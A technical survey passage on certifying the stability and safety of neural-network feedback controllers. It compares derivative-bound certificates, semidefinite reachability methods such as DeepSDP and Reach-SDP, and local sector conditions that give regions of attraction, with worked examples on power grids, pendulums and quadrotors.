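In learning curves averaged over three runs, a network with one hidden layer of five units learned most efficiently when the training objective included the smoothness penalties. Without the penalties, neither this network nor a linear controller explored effectively. In a typical control task, a five-layer network reached a cost of 41.0, about 30 percent lower than the linear controller's 58.3.

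This shows that a certified policy can improve on the linear controller beneath it. We can't tell from this comparison how close the result is to the best possible, because the linear controller was meant mainly to stabilize the plant rather than to minimize the cost.

### The New England power grid

The second experiment uses the IEEE 39-bus model of the New England power grid, a standard test case in which generators have to return to their normal frequency after a disturbance. The rotor angle $\theta_i$ of each generator obeys

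$$m_i\ddot\theta_i + d_i\dot\theta_i = p_{m,i} - p_{e,i}.$$

The policy sets the mechanical power $p_{m,i}$. The electrical power $p_{e,i}$ depends on the sines of the angle differences between generators. Each generator shares its angle and frequency only with specified other generators. As with the aircraft, a stabilizing controller is already in place.

Sparsity raised the certified Lipschitz constant by half, from 0.4 to 0.6, though the paper describes this as a doubling. In a typical control case, the learned policies reduced the control cost by 53 percent, from 50.8 to 23.9.

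Jin and Lavaei also trained policies without limiting their gradients. These initially performed slightly better than the regulated ones. After about iteration 500, their performance deteriorated while their Lipschitz constants kept growing, until they had lost all their improvement and began to destabilize the grid. Policies with regulated gradients kept most of the improvement and did not collapse.

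The comparison supports regulating gradients, but it is weaker evidence for the certificate. Jin and Lavaei suggest that the decline may have begun with noisy gradient estimates and sensitivity to the step size, which are problems of the learning algorithm. A limit of 1.5, which the certificate does not cover, might have prevented the collapse just as well. Testing the certified value would require training with several limits above and below 1.1, the largest constant certified for the grid.

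### Bounds that hold only in a region

In Theorems 3.3 and 3.4, Jin and Lavaei assume the derivative bounds on a region $\mathcal B$ but conclude that the gain is finite for every disturbance. The proof applies the lemma at every time $t$, which requires $x(t)$ to stay in $\mathcal B$, and the proof does not show that it does. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the safe policies by bounds over the whole state space, and with that definition the argument is complete for a linear plant.

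A scalar example shows that the theorem can fail as stated. Let $\dot x = -x + \pi(x) + e$, where $\pi(x) = x^3$ for $|x| \le 1.5$ and is constant beyond that, much as a tanh network levels off. For $|x| < 0.4$, the derivative of $\pi$ lies between 0 and 0.48, so the matrix inequality certifies any gain above $1/0.52 \approx 1.92$. But a disturbance $e = 1$ lasting 1.5 seconds pushes the state from 0 to about 1.16. Above 1, the policy is stronger than the plant's decay, so the state keeps rising after the disturbance ends and settles at 3.375. The output therefore has infinite energy, even though the disturbance had an energy of only 1.5.

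The storage function can repair the theorem for small disturbances. In the example, $\gamma = 2$ and $V = 2.6x^2$ satisfy the rescaled inequality, so while the state is in the region, $V$ cannot exceed 4 times the energy the disturbance has delivered so far. At the edge of the region, $|x| = 0.4$ and $V = 0.416$. A disturbance with energy below 0.104 therefore cannot push the state out, and the gain bound holds.

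Both experiments also assume that angles stay within a limited range, even if the policies satisfy their bounds everywhere. The aircraft certificate describes the sine correctly only while each roll angle stays within 90 degrees of level. Beyond that, the slope of $\sin\theta - \theta$ can reach $-2$. For the power grid, Jin and Lavaei assume that angle differences stay within 60 degrees, which they consider wide enough to include abnormal operation. A severe fault might push the differences past 60 degrees, and the certificate does not prove that the policies would prevent this.

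Jin and Lavaei published the paper in *IEEE Access* in 2020. Yin and colleagues cite it as earlier work based on partial gradients. Their own theorem, from the same year, includes a second matrix inequality to keep the certified ellipsoid inside the region where their bounds hold.

### Bounds observed in training

The one-sided signs raise a separate problem, because they come from the states that the policies happened to visit in training. A network can satisfy a bound at all of those states and violate it nearby. Consider

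$$\pi(x) = -0.5x + 0.05\tanh\big(20(x-2)\big) - 0.05\tanh\big(20(x-2.2)\big).$$

For $|x| < 1.5$, the policy's slope is $-0.5$ to within one part in a million. At $x = 2$ the slope is about $+0.5$. The two tanh terms never change the action by more than 0.1, so even a training run that passed through this region might show no effect on the reward. If a user had set the upper derivative bound at 0.05, the certificate would apply to a set of policies that excludes this one. The loop might still be stable, but the certificate would not prove it. A proof is most useful for states outside the training data, because a large disturbance can take the plant there.

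The certificate for the reported aircraft policies does not depend on the observed signs, because the limit of 1.2 uses only the sparsity that the policies' design guarantees. On the power grid, the limit without signs is 0.6, and the partial derivatives stayed between $-0.1$ and 1 or between $-1$ and 0.1. These ranges suggest that some derivatives exceeded 0.6 in magnitude. If so, the grid certificate depends on signs that nobody proved.

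Rescaling the weights doesn't solve this problem, because it limits the Lipschitz constant but not the signs of the partial derivatives. Multiplying the last layer by a small enough factor could also enforce the one-sided bounds, because every interval contains zero and the factor shrinks all the partial derivatives toward it. But choosing the factor requires knowing the largest and smallest values of each derivative over the whole region, and samples from training can only underestimate that range.

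## Constraints on each activation instead of the whole policy, from 2019

Sampling a policy can miss its steepest slope, but the slope of a single tanh unit lies between 0 and 1 at every input. The rest of a feedforward network only multiplies by known weights and adds known biases. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) therefore keep the linear part of the network exact and replace only the activation functions with quadratic constraints.

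Earlier work had already made this separation. Anderson and colleagues replaced individual tanh units with IQCs in a network with one hidden layer. In 2018 Kim, Patrón and Braatz used a standard form for networks with internal dynamics, which puts all the activation functions into one block and everything linear into another. Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022) say this form is closely related to Lur'e systems, is general enough for deep networks, and underlies the 2019 analysis. Fazlyab and colleagues applied this form to a problem without feedback, that of determining which outputs a network can produce when its input varies within a given set.

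### The matrix N

Take a policy with two hidden layers. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the vectors of inputs to the activation functions in each layer, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ the vectors of their outputs. Then

$$v_1 = W_1x + b_1, \qquad v_2 = W_2w_1 + b_2, \qquad u = W_3w_2 + b_3,$$

where the $W_i$ are weight matrices and the $b_i$ are biases. All three equations are linear, so one matrix can hold them:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v_1 \\ v_2 \end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & W_3 & b_3 \\ W_1 & 0 & 0 & b_1 \\ 0 & W_2 & 0 & b_2 \end{bmatrix}}_{N} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w_1 \\ w_2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad w_1 = \phi(v_1), \quad w_2 = \phi(v_2).$$

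Here $\phi$ applies the same scalar function, such as tanh, to every entry. The notation $N$ comes from Yin and colleagues, who based a stability theorem on it. For their pendulum policy, with 2 states and 64 units, $N$ has 65 rows and 67 columns. Its last column is zero because the network has no biases.

Substituting $u$ into a linear plant $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$ again gives Lur'e's problem, with 64 scalar nonlinear functions in the loop instead of one. The same rewriting works when the network is part of the plant model, and Shah and Cortés (2025) use it in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* to design a controller for a plant whose dynamics include trained networks.

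### Constraints for tanh and ReLU

Here $v$ and $w$ are the input and output of one unit, and $v'$ and $w'$ are another input-output pair of the same unit. The following constraints hold for all inputs.

| Property | Constraint | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector $[0,1]$ | $w(v-w) \ge 0$ | yes | yes, with equality |
| Slope $[0,1]$ | $(w-w')\big((v-v')-(w-w')\big) \ge 0$ | yes | yes |
| Bounded output | $1-w^2 \ge 0$ | yes | no |
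| Linear lower bounds | $w \ge 0$ and $w \ge v$ | no | yes |
| Coupling of units $i$ and $j$ | $(w_i-w_j)\big((v_i-v_j)-(w_i-w_j)\big) \ge 0$ | yes | yes |

The sector equality $w(v-w)=0$ and the two linear lower bounds describe a single ReLU exactly. The equality means that $w$ is either $0$ or $v$, and the lower bounds make it the larger of the two. The equality's multiplier can have either sign because an equality stays true when multiplied by a negative number.

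The coupling constraint applies the slope bound to two units at once. If both units use the same activation function, their input-output pairs are two points on one graph. Consider the small network

$$u = \tanh(x+0.1) - \tanh(x).$$

At $x = 2$, the sector bounds alone allow the first unit to output 0 to 2.1 and the second 0 to 2, so $u$ could be between $-2$ and 2.1. The inputs of the two units always differ by 0.1, so the coupling constraint reduces the range to $0 \le u \le 0.1$. The true value of $u$ is about 0.006.

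Coupling compares two units at the same network input and doesn't extend to the changes between two network inputs. If the input of one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 while that of another rises from $-1$ to 0, both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. The coupling inequality applied to these changes would read $1 \cdot (0-1) \ge 0$, which is false. To bound how fast outputs change, it is safe to use each unit's slope constraint separately, as both *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* and Shah and Cortés do.

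Other constraints hold only locally, while the input of each unit stays within a known interval. For $|v| \le 1$, tanh lies in the narrower sector $[0.76, 1]$. A ReLU is linear if its input never changes sign, with $w = v$ for nonnegative inputs and $w = 0$ for nonpositive ones. Fazlyab and colleagues find the intervals by interval bound propagation, which carries lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. The constraints are valid only for network inputs in the set where the propagation started.

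### From a box of inputs to a set of outputs

Suppose that each input $x_j$ lies between $\underline x_j$ and $\bar x_j$, and that we want to prove $c^\top u \le d$ for a given direction $c$. The box is itself a set of quadratic constraints, since $(x_j - \underline x_j)(\bar x_j - x_j) \ge 0$ exactly when $x_j$ is within its limits. With the sector constraints alone, the test looks for multipliers $\gamma_j \ge 0$ and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

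$$c^\top u - d + \sum_j \gamma_j (x_j - \underline x_j)(\bar x_j - x_j) + \sum_i \lambda_i w_i(v_i - w_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } w.$$

The matrix $N$ expresses $u$ and $v$ in terms of $x$ and $w$, so the left side is a quadratic form in the vector $(x, w, 1)$, and the condition is an LMI. For any input in the box and the unit outputs it produces, both sums are non-negative, so $c^\top u \le d$. Other constraints can be included by adding terms.

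One unit with $u = w$ and $-1 \le x \le 1$ is small enough to check by hand. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, $\lambda = 1$ and $d = 1$, the left side is

$$w - 1 + \tfrac12(1-x^2) + w(x-w) = -\tfrac12(x-w)^2 - \tfrac12(1-w)^2,$$

which is never positive. The output therefore cannot exceed 1. This is exact for a ReLU, but a tanh unit reaches only 0.76. The proof uses only the sector $[0,1]$, which also contains the function $w = x$.

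Since $d$ appears linearly, a semidefinite program can minimize it to find the best bound in the direction $c$. Repeating this for several directions gives a polytope that contains every possible output, and a variant of the program gives an ellipsoid. Fazlyab and colleagues call the method DeepSDP and tested it on random ReLU networks with one output and 10 inputs, each ranging from 0.8 to 1.2. The table gives the average upper bound on the output over 100 networks, and the exact maximum where a mixed-integer program could find it.

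| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite relaxation | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

DeepSDP's average is about 5 percent too high with one hidden layer and 24 percent too high with two. For deeper networks, we can't tell how much of the growth in the average is real rather than error, because random networks amplify their inputs more with each added layer. DeepSDP took 0.8 seconds for one layer and 165 seconds for five, while the linear program's running time was negligible. The exact method took 0.04 seconds for one layer and 26 seconds for two.

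Coupling units in different layers made the bounds much tighter. Removing the couplings within a layer did not loosen the bounds in these experiments, although the example with two tanh units shows that it can. Most couplings were redundant. Fazlyab and colleagues left open how to tell in advance which pairs are worth including.

The same program can prove a property of a closed loop. If every state in a set leads to a next state in the same set, the state never leaves it. Fazlyab and colleagues tried this on

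$$x(k+1) = 1.2\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}x(k) + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{bmatrix}u(k), \qquad |u| \le 1,$$

with a network of 32 and 16 units. They had trained it to imitate model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. The largest such set that they found was the square $|x_1|, |x_2| \le 0.65$.

The square is small compared with the permitted range of $\pm 5$, but no policy could keep the state inside a much larger one. From the corner $(a,a)$, the strongest available action, $u = -1$, leads to $x_1 = 2.4a - 1$, which exceeds $a$ whenever $a$ is greater than about 0.71. The proven square is therefore at least 91 percent as wide as the largest possible one. A different shape might have covered more states.

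### Reach-SDP: one step at a time

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) computes a sequence of sets that contain the possible states after one step, two steps and so on. This is useful because many closed loops have no convenient set that maps into itself, or have to reach a target by a deadline. The plant is linear but may vary with time, $x_{t+1} = A_tx_t + B_tu_t + c_t$. The semidefinite program bounds this next state rather than the network's output, and the set found for one step becomes the input set for the next.

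The method also handles limits on the actuators without further approximation of the plant. Clipping an action to the range from $\underline u$ to $\bar u$ takes two ReLU operations,

$$z = \max(\pi(x) - \underline u,\,0) + \underline u, \qquad u = \bar u - \max(\bar u - z,\,0),$$

so Hu and colleagues attach them to the network as two extra layers.

Hu and colleagues first tested Reach-SDP on a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration the policy controls, with one-second steps and a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 ReLU units. All states with position between 2.5 and 3 and velocity within $\pm 0.25$ had to come within 0.25 of the origin in both coordinates after six steps, with the speed never above 1. Reach-SDP verified this using eight-sided polytopes, solving one semidefinite program per side at every step. Hu and colleagues describe the outer sets as tight and plot them against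 the exact ones, but give no ratio of areas.

The second system is a quadrotor with six states (three positions and three velocities), controlled by a network with two layers of 32 units. The plant becomes linear if the tangents of the pitch and roll angles are used as control actions. Hu and colleagues started from a small ellipsoid of initial states and computed ten ellipsoids at intervals of 0.1 seconds. They report that the quadrotor reaches a target box after one second while staying within all its limits.

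However, the printed numbers cannot all be right. One horizontal position starts at about 4.7 and has to be at most 3.5 a second later, which requires an average speed of at least about 1.2, but the stated limit on each velocity is 1. The plots show only positions, so the verification may have covered only the position limits.

Errors accumulate in this kind of computation because each step starts from a set that already contains unreachable states. The error also depends on the shape of the sets. If a plant only rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, the true set never grows, but enclosing it in an upright square at each step multiplies the side length by $\sqrt2$, and by 32 after ten steps. Well-chosen sides avoid this growth in two dimensions, but they are hard to find in higher dimensions, so Hu and colleagues switch to ellipsoids for the quadrotor.

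The guarantee also holds only up to the last step analyzed, whereas a Lyapunov function covers all future time. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the semidefinite program with a linear one, which scales better, and splits the set of starting states into parts to get tighter estimates of the reachable sets.

### The two descriptions compared

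Consider a policy with 4 states, 1 action and 64 units. Its matrix $N$ has 65 rows and 69 columns. A test for convergence with a quadratic Lyapunov function then has the following size:

| | Derivative bounds on the policy | Sector bound on each unit | Sector bounds and all couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix inequality | 8 | 68 | 68 |
| Multipliers | 4 | 64 | 2,080 |
| Unknown entries of $P$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

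Bounding the L2 gain against noise on the action adds one row. One step of Reach-SDP needs 71 rows, because the vector also contains the two clipping layers and the constant 1. Increasing the number of units from 64 to 640 doesn't change the size of the derivative-bound test, but the unit-by-unit test grows to 644 rows and the number of possible couplings rises to 204,480.

Unlike Jin and Lavaei's certificate, a proof from activation constraints does not automatically carry over to a retrained policy, because new weights change $N$. The old $P$ and multipliers may still work, and checking them on the new matrix takes only an eigenvalue calculation. If they fail, the solver has to search for new ones.

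In return, activation constraints retain information about how the weights combine the inputs, which separate derivative bounds discard. Suppose that

$$\dot x_1 = -0.5x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -0.5x_2 + u, \qquad u = \tanh(x_1 - x_2).$$

The partial derivatives of the policy lie in $[0,1]$ and $[-1,0]$. These bounds also allow $u = x_1$, under which $x_1$ grows, so no test based on them alone can succeed. In the actual policy the two derivatives always have the same magnitude. The description with $N$ preserves this, since it has one unit with input $v = x_1 - x_2$ and output $w = u$. Let $s = x_1 + x_2$ and $V = s^2 + 5v^2$. With multiplier 10 on the sector constraint,

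$$\dot V + 10\,w(v-w) = -(s-2w)^2 - 5(v-w)^2 - w^2,$$

which is negative unless $s$, $v$ and $w$ are all zero. The closed loop therefore converges from every starting state.

Derivative bounds on the whole policy can be tighter than activation constraints. The slope of $\tanh(x+0.1) - \tanh(x)$ never exceeds 0.08 in magnitude, so derivative bounds easily certify this policy on the plant $\dot x = -0.5x + u$. Global slope bounds on the two units separately allow one unit to have slope 1 while the other has slope 0. The policy could then have any slope from $-1$ to 1, but the closed loop is guaranteed to be stable only if the slope stays below 0.5, so these separate bounds cannot certify it. An analyst can also use activation constraints to prove a bound on the whole policy, as the Lipschitz method LipSDP does, and then use that bound in the smaller closed-loop test.

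## Local sectors and certified regions around an equilibrium, from 2020

Some policies stabilize a plant only near its equilibrium, and a test that uses only global constraints must fail on them. A policy with a single tanh unit is enough to show this. Let

$$x(k+1) = 1.1\,x(k) + \pi(x(k)), \qquad \pi(x) = -0.6\tanh x.$$

Without control, the state grows by 10 percent per step. Near zero the policy acts like $-0.6x$, so the closed loop halves the state at each step. Far from zero the policy's output levels off at a magnitude of 0.6, while the growth of $0.1x$ per step keeps increasing. The two effects cancel at $x \approx \pm 6.0$. The state converges to zero if it starts between these points and diverges if it starts beyond them.

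The global sector of tanh, $[0,1]$, also contains a unit that always outputs zero, which would leave the plant unstable. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, proved a general version of this for models with tanh-like units. Their global matrix inequality has a solution only if the loop is stable both with every unit replaced by zero and with every unit replaced by a straight line of slope 1. A plant that depends on its network for stability fails the first condition, so the analyst has to restrict the region.

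### Tangents and chords

On an interval $[-r,r]$, the analyst can bound either the slope of tanh or its sector. The slope lies between $\operatorname{sech}^2 r$ and 1, so the closed loop's slope is at most $1.1 - 0.6\operatorname{sech}^2 r$. This is below 1 when $\operatorname{sech}^2 r > 1/6$, which allows $r$ up to about 1.54. The sector bound uses the slopes of chords from the origin to the graph, which lie between $\tanh(r)/r$ and 1. The next state is therefore $x$ times a number between 0.5 and $1.1 - 0.6\tanh(r)/r$. The upper bound is below 1 when $\tanh(r)/r > 1/6$, which allows $r$ up to about 6.0, the true limit.

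At $r = 3$, the tangent to tanh has a slope of 0.01, but the chord from the origin has a slope of 0.33. The chord's slope is the average of the tangent slopes between 0 and $r$. The lower derivative bound instead uses the smallest tangent slope in $[-r, r]$, which occurs only at the ends.

Derivative bounds cover a smaller region because they guarantee a stronger property. If the closed loop's slope stays between 0.5 and some number below 1, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at every step. This no longer holds beyond 1.54. Trajectories that start at 3.0 and 3.1 both converge to zero, but after one step they are at about 2.703 and 2.812, which is farther apart. Shah and Cortés call such constraints on pairs of points *incremental*. Proving convergence to a known equilibrium does not require the incremental property.

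Slope bounds are useful when the equilibrium is not known exactly. For example, adding a constant push of 0.1 to every step moves the equilibrium to about 0.20 and shifts the true region of attraction from $(-6,6)$ to about $(-7,5)$. The slope bounds still apply at the new equilibrium, unlike the old sector bound.

### Offset local sectors

Yin and colleagues based their 2020 certificate on sectors of this kind, one for each unit in the network. Let $\nu_*$ be a unit's input at the equilibrium, and write $\Delta\nu = \nu - \nu_*$ and $\Delta\varphi = \varphi(\nu) - \varphi(\nu_*)$. The activation function $\varphi$ satisfies the *offset local sector* $[\alpha,\beta]$ if

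$$(\Delta\varphi - \alpha\,\Delta\nu)(\beta\,\Delta\nu - \Delta\varphi) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } \nu \in [\underline\nu, \bar\nu].$$

For tanh, $\beta = 1$ is always valid, and $\alpha$ is the smaller of the chord slopes from $\nu_*$ to the two ends of the interval. With $\nu_* = 1$ and the interval $[0,2]$, these slopes are 0.76 and 0.20, so $\alpha = 0.20$. We can also lower $\beta$ to 0.76, since no chord from $\nu_*$ inside this interval is steeper. The resulting sector $[0.20, 0.76]$ is much narrower than the global sector $[0,1]$.

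The offset matters whenever the units are not at zero in equilibrium, either because the network has biases or the plant needs a constant control action. In an earlier version of the paper, Yin and colleagues analysed a car on a bend with a 200 m radius. The car settles 29 cm to one side of the reference line with its wheels turned, and each unit's sector must be centred on that unit's input at this equilibrium. A bend with a different radius has a different equilibrium, so it needs its own certificate.

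To find the interval for each unit, the user chooses limits on the inputs of the first layer and carries them forward by interval bound propagation. If the outputs of one layer have midpoints $c_j$ and half-widths $r_j$, then a unit in the next layer with weights $y_j$ and bias $b$ has an input within

$$\sum_j y_jc_j + b \;\pm\; \sum_j |y_j|\,r_j.$$

If two first-layer tanh units have inputs within $\pm 0.5$, their outputs stay within $\pm 0.46$. A second-layer unit that adds these outputs with weights 1 and $-2$ then has an input within $\pm 1.39$. The resulting sectors are $[0.92, 1]$ in the first layer and $[0.64, 1]$ in the second.

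The intervals tend to be too wide because the formula allows for all units reaching their extremes at once. If both first-layer units received the same input, the second-layer input could not exceed 0.46 in magnitude, a third of the computed limit. This error grows with depth and makes the sectors of later layers looser than necessary.

### The two matrix conditions

Theorem 1 of Yin and colleagues covers a linear plant $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$. All signals are deviations from their equilibrium values, and the vectors $v$ and $w$ contain the inputs and outputs of all units. The matrix $N$, which holds the network's weights, gives $u$ and $v$ as linear functions of $x$ and $w$. The matrix $R_V$ maps $(x,w)$ to $(x,u)$, and $R_\phi$ maps $(x,w)$ to $(v,w)$.

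The solver looks for a positive definite $P$ and multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$. Put the multipliers on the diagonal of $\Lambda$ and the sector limits on the diagonals of $D_\alpha$ and $D_\beta$. The *decrease condition* is

$$R_V^\top \begin{bmatrix} A^\top PA - P & A^\top PB \\ B^\top PA & B^\top PB \end{bmatrix} R_V + R_\phi^\top \begin{bmatrix} -2D_\alpha D_\beta\Lambda & (D_\alpha + D_\beta)\Lambda \\ (D_\alpha + D_\beta)\Lambda & -2\Lambda \end{bmatrix} R_\phi \prec 0.$$

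The *containment condition* applies to each first-layer unit $i$, with weights $W_i$ (a row vector) and an input that may move at most $\delta_i$ from its equilibrium value:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \delta_i^2 & W_i \\ W_i^\top & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The names are ours, but they describe what the conditions do. Multiplying the decrease condition by $(x,w)$ on both sides gives, with $V(x) = x^\top Px$,

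$$V(x(k+1)) - V(x(k)) + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i - \alpha_iv_i)(\beta_iv_i - w_i) < 0$$

at every nonzero $(x,w)$. This is the S-procedure in discrete time. Wherever the local sectors hold, the sum is non-negative, so $V$ decreases.

The containment condition guarantees that they do hold on the ellipsoid $\{x : x^\top Px \le 1\}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$|W_ix| \le \sqrt{W_iP^{-1}W_i^\top}\,\sqrt{x^\top Px},$$

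and some point on the boundary of the ellipsoid attains equality. The largest value of $|W_ix|$ on the ellipsoid is therefore $\sqrt{W_iP^{-1}W_i^\top}$, and the matrix inequality is equivalent to requiring that this be at most $\delta_i$. No accuracy is lost here. The ellipsoid fits between the limits exactly when the condition holds.

In the tanh example with $r = 3$, the sector is $[0.33, 1]$. The values $P = 1/9$ and $\lambda = 1/18$ satisfy both conditions. Multiplied by 9, the decrease condition reads

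$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.122 & 0.006 \\ 0.006 & -0.640 \end{bmatrix} \prec 0,$$

and the ellipsoid $x^2/9 \le 1$ is the interval $[-3,3]$, which just fits.

### Why the state stays where the sectors hold

Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, point out that a trajectory can start in the region where a local sector bound holds and then leave it. Suppose the analysis of a pendulum assumes angles within 0.73 rad. A pendulum that starts at 0.70 rad and moves outward at 2 rad/s satisfies this assumption at first, but reaches 0.74 rad after one 0.02 s step.

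The two conditions rule this out by induction. Suppose that $x(k)$ is in the ellipsoid. The containment condition keeps the first layer's inputs within their limits, and interval propagation guarantees the same for all later layers, so every local sector holds at step $k$. The decrease condition then gives $V(x(k+1)) < V(x(k)) \le 1$ unless the state is already at the equilibrium, so $x(k+1)$ is also in the ellipsoid. The same argument applies at every later step. Since $V$ falls at each step, the state converges to the equilibrium, and the ellipsoid is therefore an inner estimate of the region of attraction.

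The argument needs the sectors only at $x(k)$ and concludes directly that $x(k+1)$ is inside the region, so it holds even though a discrete-time state could jump over the boundary without touching it. Jin and Lavaei's 2018 theorems lacked this step from $x(k)$ to $x(k+1)$.

### From convergence to state limits

An ellipsoid that the state never leaves can also prove that the plant stays within physical limits. Suppose that a limit has the form $h^\top x \le 1$. For a wall 0.5 rad from upright, $h = (2, 0)$. The same Cauchy-Schwarz argument shows that the whole ellipsoid satisfies the limit exactly when

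$$h^\top P^{-1}h \le 1.$$

This is again a linear matrix inequality in $P$, with $1$ and $h^\top$ replacing $\delta_i^2$ and $W_i$, so the solver can include one for each limit. The ellipsoid is symmetric about the equilibrium, so the condition also enforces $h^\top x \ge -1$.

For example, suppose that the solver has found

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P^{-1} \approx \begin{bmatrix} 0.33 & -0.67 \\ -0.67 & 3.33 \end{bmatrix}$$

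for a pendulum with state $(\theta, \dot\theta)$. A start at rest is in the ellipsoid if $5\theta^2 \le 1$, that is, up to 0.45 rad. But the ellipse is tilted and its widest point is at $\sqrt{0.33} \approx 0.58$ rad, so the proof doesn't exclude a swing past the wall at 0.5 rad. Indeed $h^\top P^{-1}h = 1.33$, and the test fails.

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller ellipsoid of the same shape, $x^\top Px \le c$, which the state also never leaves. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives the largest $c$ for which the ellipsoid fits inside a box of state limits. This $c$ is the smallest ratio, over all coordinates, of the box's squared half-width to the matching diagonal entry of $P^{-1}$. Here $c = 0.25/0.33 = 0.75$, which certifies starts at rest up to 0.39 rad. That method fixes $P$ beforehand from the linearized plant. Including the limit in the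 semidefinite program instead lets the solver change the ellipsoid's shape, which may lose less of the region than shrinking it.

In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) train networks to satisfy the same kind of conditions. They start the interval propagation from the smallest box around the permitted states, so a single set of containment conditions keeps the state within its limits and the sectors valid.

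### Choosing the input bound

The user must choose the limits $\delta_i$ before the solver starts. Small limits give narrow sectors, which make the decrease condition easier to satisfy, but they also confine the ellipsoid to a small region. Raising the limits gives the ellipsoid more room but widens the sectors, and at some point the decrease condition becomes infeasible. In the small network with weights 1 and $-2$, doubling the limit from 0.5 to 1 reduces the sector's lower bound from 0.92 to 0.76 in the first layer and from 0.64 to 0.43 in the second.

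The solver can't choose $\delta_i$ itself, because the sector limits depend on $\delta_i$ through a chain of tanh functions and then multiply $\lambda_i$, so the problem would no longer be linear in the unknowns. Yin and colleagues therefore give all first-layer units the same limit $\delta$ and search over a grid of values. Separate limits for 32 units might give a larger region, but a grid with ten values for each would have $10^{32}$ points. The largest feasible $\delta$ is not necessarily the best, because near the limit of feasibility the constraints leave little room to vary the shape of $P$. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* deals with the same choice for a controller of heat-like diffusion, and introduces an artificial set of state limits solely to tighten the sectors.

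For a saturation at $\pm 1$ there is a way to avoid the grid. Let $\mathrm{dz}(y) = y - \mathrm{sat}(y)$ be the part of the input $y$ that it cuts off. For any row vector $H$,

$$\mathrm{dz}(y)\,\big(\mathrm{sat}(y) + Hx\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } |Hx| \le 1.$$

If $|y| \le 1$, the left side is zero. If $y > 1$, both factors are non-negative, because $\mathrm{sat}(y) = 1$ and $Hx \ge -1$. The case $y < -1$ follows by symmetry. After a change of variables, $H$ enters the matrix inequality linearly, so the solver can choose the region $|Hx| \le 1$ together with the ellipsoid inside it.

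La Bella and colleagues extended this to tanh and similar functions, for a recurrent network that models the plant under linear state feedback. They write tanh as a saturation minus a remainder, $\psi(y) = \mathrm{sat}(y) - \tanh(y)$, and bound the remainder by a global sector $[0,\theta]$. The largest ratio $\psi(y)/y$ occurs at $y = 1$, so $\theta \approx 0.24$. This leads to a single semidefinite program with no search over input bounds. The drawback is that the remainder's sector is fixed, whereas a local sector of tanh narrows as the region shrinks. They also propose a second method that solves a sequence of such programs.

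### Plants with uncertain parts

Real plants are rarely linear, and Theorem 2 of Yin and colleagues adds a perturbation $\Delta$ to the linear model:

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B_1q(k) + B_2u(k), \qquad q = \Delta(p),$$

where $p$ is a linear combination of $x$, $q$ and $u$. The perturbation may stand for a known nonlinear term, a delay or dynamics that the model leaves out. As in Jin and Lavaei's theorem for nonlinear plants, it satisfies an integral quadratic constraint on the output $r$ of a filter with state $\psi$:

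$$\sum_{k=0}^{T} r(k)^\top M\,r(k) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } T \ge 0.$$

Here $V$ is a quadratic function of the extended state $\zeta = (x,\psi)$ and may rise at an individual step, but adding up the decrease inequalities from the start gives

$$V(\zeta(T+1)) \le V(\zeta(0)) - \varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{T}|\zeta(k)|^2$$

for some $\varepsilon > 0$. So $V$ never exceeds its starting value and the extended state converges. The induction works as before, except that it has to go back to the starting value each time instead of to the previous step.

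The filter exists only in the analysis, so the analyst can set its initial state to zero. The certified starting states are then those with $x^\top P_xx \le 1$, where $P_x$ is the upper left block of $P$. Once the loop is running, the filter state is no longer zero, and $x$ can leave this smaller ellipsoid while $\zeta$ stays inside the larger one. To enforce a state limit with the certificate, the analyst must therefore test the vector $(h,0)$ against the full $P^{-1}$. Testing $h$ against $P_x^{-1}$ covers only the starting states and can miss a later violation.

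### The off-by-one constraint

A sector bound treats each time step separately, so it allows a unit to respond differently to the same input at different times. The *off-by-one IQC* links consecutive steps. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014) introduced it in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, where they treat an algorithm such as gradient descent as a linear system in feedback with the gradient of the function it minimizes. For a scalar function with slopes in $[m,L]$ and an equilibrium at zero, it states that

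$$(w_0 - mv_0)(Lv_0 - w_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{k}(w_t - mv_t)\big(L(v_t - v_{t-1}) - (w_t - w_{t-1})\big) \ge 0$$

for every $k$.

The proof is short for tanh, with $m = 0$ and $L = 1$. Let $s_t = v_t - w_t$, and set $s_{-1} = 0$. The left side becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} w_t\,(s_t - s_{t-1}).$$

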